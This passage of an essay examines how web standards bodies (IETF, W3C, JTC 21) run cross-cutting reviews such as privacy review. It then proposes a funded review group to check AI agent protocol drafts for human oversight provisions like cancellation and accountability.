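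The power to block can also cause long delays without changing products. Cookies, the small files that let websites recognize a returning browser, are an early example. Kristol, who edited the IETF's two cookie standards, reports in *HTTP Cookies* (2001) that a privacy dispute caused their longest delays. The steering group wanted stricter safeguards than the working group could agree on. The standards discouraged cookies from third parties such as advertisers, but the leading browsers kept accepting them by default.

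### W3C's horizontal reviews

W3C calls checking many groups' specifications against one concern "horizontal review". W3C's *Horizontal Groups* lists five groups that did this as of June 2026, for accessibility, internationalization, privacy, security and overall architecture. They can also review charters, so they can object before technical work starts if a charter wrongly excludes something. They may also review proposals from outside W3C.

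Specification authors first answer the reviewers' questionnaires themselves. W3C's *Document Review* advises them to request reviews after the first public draft and again before the specification becomes a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage at which W3C invites wider implementation. If reviewers find a serious problem, they can attach a "needs-resolution" label, which the authors are not allowed to remove.

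A specification's authors can still ask to move forward without the reviewers' agreement. W3C's staff then assess the dispute, and the reviewers can file a formal objection, which the W3C Council decides. The reviewers can't veto a specification on their own.

The main weakness of these groups is a shortage of reviewers. W3C warns authors not to expect a review within two weeks, because a group may not find someone free to do it in that time. The CSS Working Group's *Wide Review*, a guide for people who write web page layout standards, mentions the internationalization group's "huge workload" and recommends giving it a couple of months' notice. If reviewers don't reply, the authors may stop waiting and ask to proceed. W3C's staff then consider who had a reasonable opportunity to review the document, so an overworked group can miss its chance.

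W3C has tried to start reviews earlier. At its November 2025 conference, Atkinson and Fischer presented updated resources and review stages for accessibility in *Building it in vs. Bolting it on*. W3C has also dropped a late approval stage that working groups considered an unnecessary delay. PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* reports that specifications still need wide review.

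### The record on privacy

Privacy is a useful comparison for human oversight because it also affects many protocols and mostly benefits people who are not on the committees. In 2003, two researchers proposed that the IETF assess the public policy effects of every standard it adopted. *Facilitate, don't mandate* (Rabkin, Doty and Mulligan, 2010) reports that the idea met with "near-total apathy" and received no public comments. The paper proposes helping engineers with policy questions instead of requiring another assessment.

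A 2010 workshop on internet privacy suggested that the IETF create a privacy directorate and that W3C look into forming a privacy interest group, according to the report that Cooper edited for the Internet Architecture Board. Both groups were formed, but the IETF closed its directorate for lack of activity, as Doty (2015) reports in *Reviewing for Privacy in Internet and Web Standard-Setting*. The W3C group survived, and a Privacy Working Group now handles W3C's privacy reviews.

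Doty also counted mentions of security and privacy in published standards. After the IETF began requiring a security section, nearly all its documents mentioned security, while mentions of privacy levelled off at about 20%. At W3C, which had no such requirement, about 35% of documents mentioned security and 20% mentioned privacy. Mentioning security doesn't make a protocol safer. Besides the required section, security at the IETF had regular reviewers and two area directors who could block a document, and the counts don't show how much each contributed. The IETF participants Doty interviewed gave much of the credit to the area directors. One recalled that free lunches first attracted people to the security directorate, which kept going once it was organized.

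Reviewers can also miss a problem that becomes obvious later. *Battery Status Not Included* (Bentham's Gaze, 2017) discusses a W3C standard that let websites read the charge of a visitor's battery. An early version described the effect on privacy as minimal, so browsers did not have to ask for permission. Researchers later showed that precise readings could help websites track people, and Firefox removed websites' access to the feature. The same could happen with an agent standard, because some risks appear only when companies combine it with other software. Reviewers would therefore need to look at the standard again after people start using it.

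Good work in one organization may also fail to carry over to another. The IETF's Geopriv group developed protocols that let people attach rules to their location data, such as who may see it and for how long. In *Privacy Issues of the W3C Geolocation API*, Doty, Mulligan and Wilde (2010) compare these protocols with the location standard W3C wrote for browsers. The IETF had the privacy expertise but no authority over W3C's text, and W3C's group did not adopt the Geopriv approach, which critics considered too complex.

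No one seems to have published a count of how many horizontal reviews led to a substantive change. Researchers could produce one from W3C's trackers by taking every issue with a "needs-resolution" label, checking whether the specification changed before the issue closed, and asking independent engineers whether the change mattered.

### JTC 21's inclusiveness group

The European committee's task group on inclusiveness helps under-represented groups follow and join the work, but it has no formal stage for reviewing drafts and no power to delay them.

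Even keeping people informed is difficult. In the group's November 2025 newsletter, ETUC acknowledged that no contributor could attend the international AI committee's meeting in Sydney, so the contributors relied on the meeting documents. ETUC can't give details of the drafts in the newsletter, so it directs readers to their national standards body.

JTC 21's working groups also coordinate directly. According to the same newsletter, the cybersecurity group had finished talks with the other groups to make the drafts consistent, but its own draft still needed a rewrite after the Commission checked it. The talks may have made the drafts more consistent, but they did not replace review by an outsider with the authority to send a draft back.

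### A review group for agent oversight

A standing oversight group could begin with a one-page questionnaire. Authors would state who can stop a task, what happens if an agent is unreachable, what record remains and who is responsible for the agent. For anything they left out, they would name the group that had agreed to handle it. If WIMSE declined work that agentproto had assigned to it, the reviewers would add that work to a public list of gaps and ask both groups' area directors to settle the matter.

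This would do more than coordination by charter because someone would have the job of looking for gaps. It would still need a mandate from each organization.

| Organization | Possible mandate | Who could hold up a document |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | The steering group creates an oversight directorate | An area director |
| W3C | Charters name the group as an outside reviewer | The W3C Council, after a formal objection |
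| AAIF | Maintainers agree to answer every review | MCP's lead maintainers or A2A's steering committee |
| ISO and CEN-CENELEC | Liaison status, or places through national bodies | National bodies, through their votes |

The AAIF would be the hardest case because outsiders have no independent body to appeal to. The AAIF could at least require a public written answer within 30 days and let a panel from outside the project publish its own opinion. At JTC 21, reviewers would need access to confidential drafts and could publish their findings only in general terms unless CEN and CENELEC changed the rules.

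Paying the reviewers would make deadlines more realistic. If the organizations produced 60 relevant documents a year, and each needed two reviewers for 30 hours each, including a second look, the work would take 3,600 hours, or about 2.2 full-time experts. At the rates assumed earlier for European experts, that would cost roughly €230,000 a year, less than one platinum member pays the AAIF. The estimate leaves out administration, and it could be far too low if AI produces many more drafts. Reviewers could limit the work by reviewing only charters and drafts that a group has adopted.

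Early reviews need not add much delay. If a working group takes 18 months on a protocol, reviewers can spend four weeks each on the charter and the first adopted draft while the engineers keep working. A late review could take much longer to act on, because a new rule on cancellation might require changes to several protocols. If the reviewers miss a deadline, the document could go ahead with a public note that nobody has reviewed it for oversight. That would put some pressure on both sides without letting the reviewers block a document by delaying.

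The same companies could still run the group, since they employ many of the people who understand these protocols. IETF's *Security Area Directorate (secdir)* lists more than 80 reviewers, including Yaroslav Rosomakho of Zscaler, who helped write WIMSE's agent draft, and Richard Barnes of Cisco, who questioned the agentproto plan. Excluding such people would waste their expertise. The group could instead limit each employer to two reviewers, as the IETF's nominating committee does with its members, and bar anyone from reviewing a colleague's draft. At least one of each document's two reviewers should work for an organization that doesn't sell agents or agent security.

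A specialist group might also give everyone else an excuse to ignore oversight. The authors should therefore answer the questionnaire themselves before a reviewer sees the draft, as W3C's authors do for privacy.

The IETF could try the idea without waiting for the other organizations. It could appoint one oversight adviser for DAWN, WIMSE, OAuth and any agentproto group, and have volunteers review some of the drafts early. If 40 agent drafts were suitable, the IETF could choose 20 at random for review. A year later, people who did not know which drafts had been reviewed could count how many in each half specified what happens when an agent misses a cancellation.
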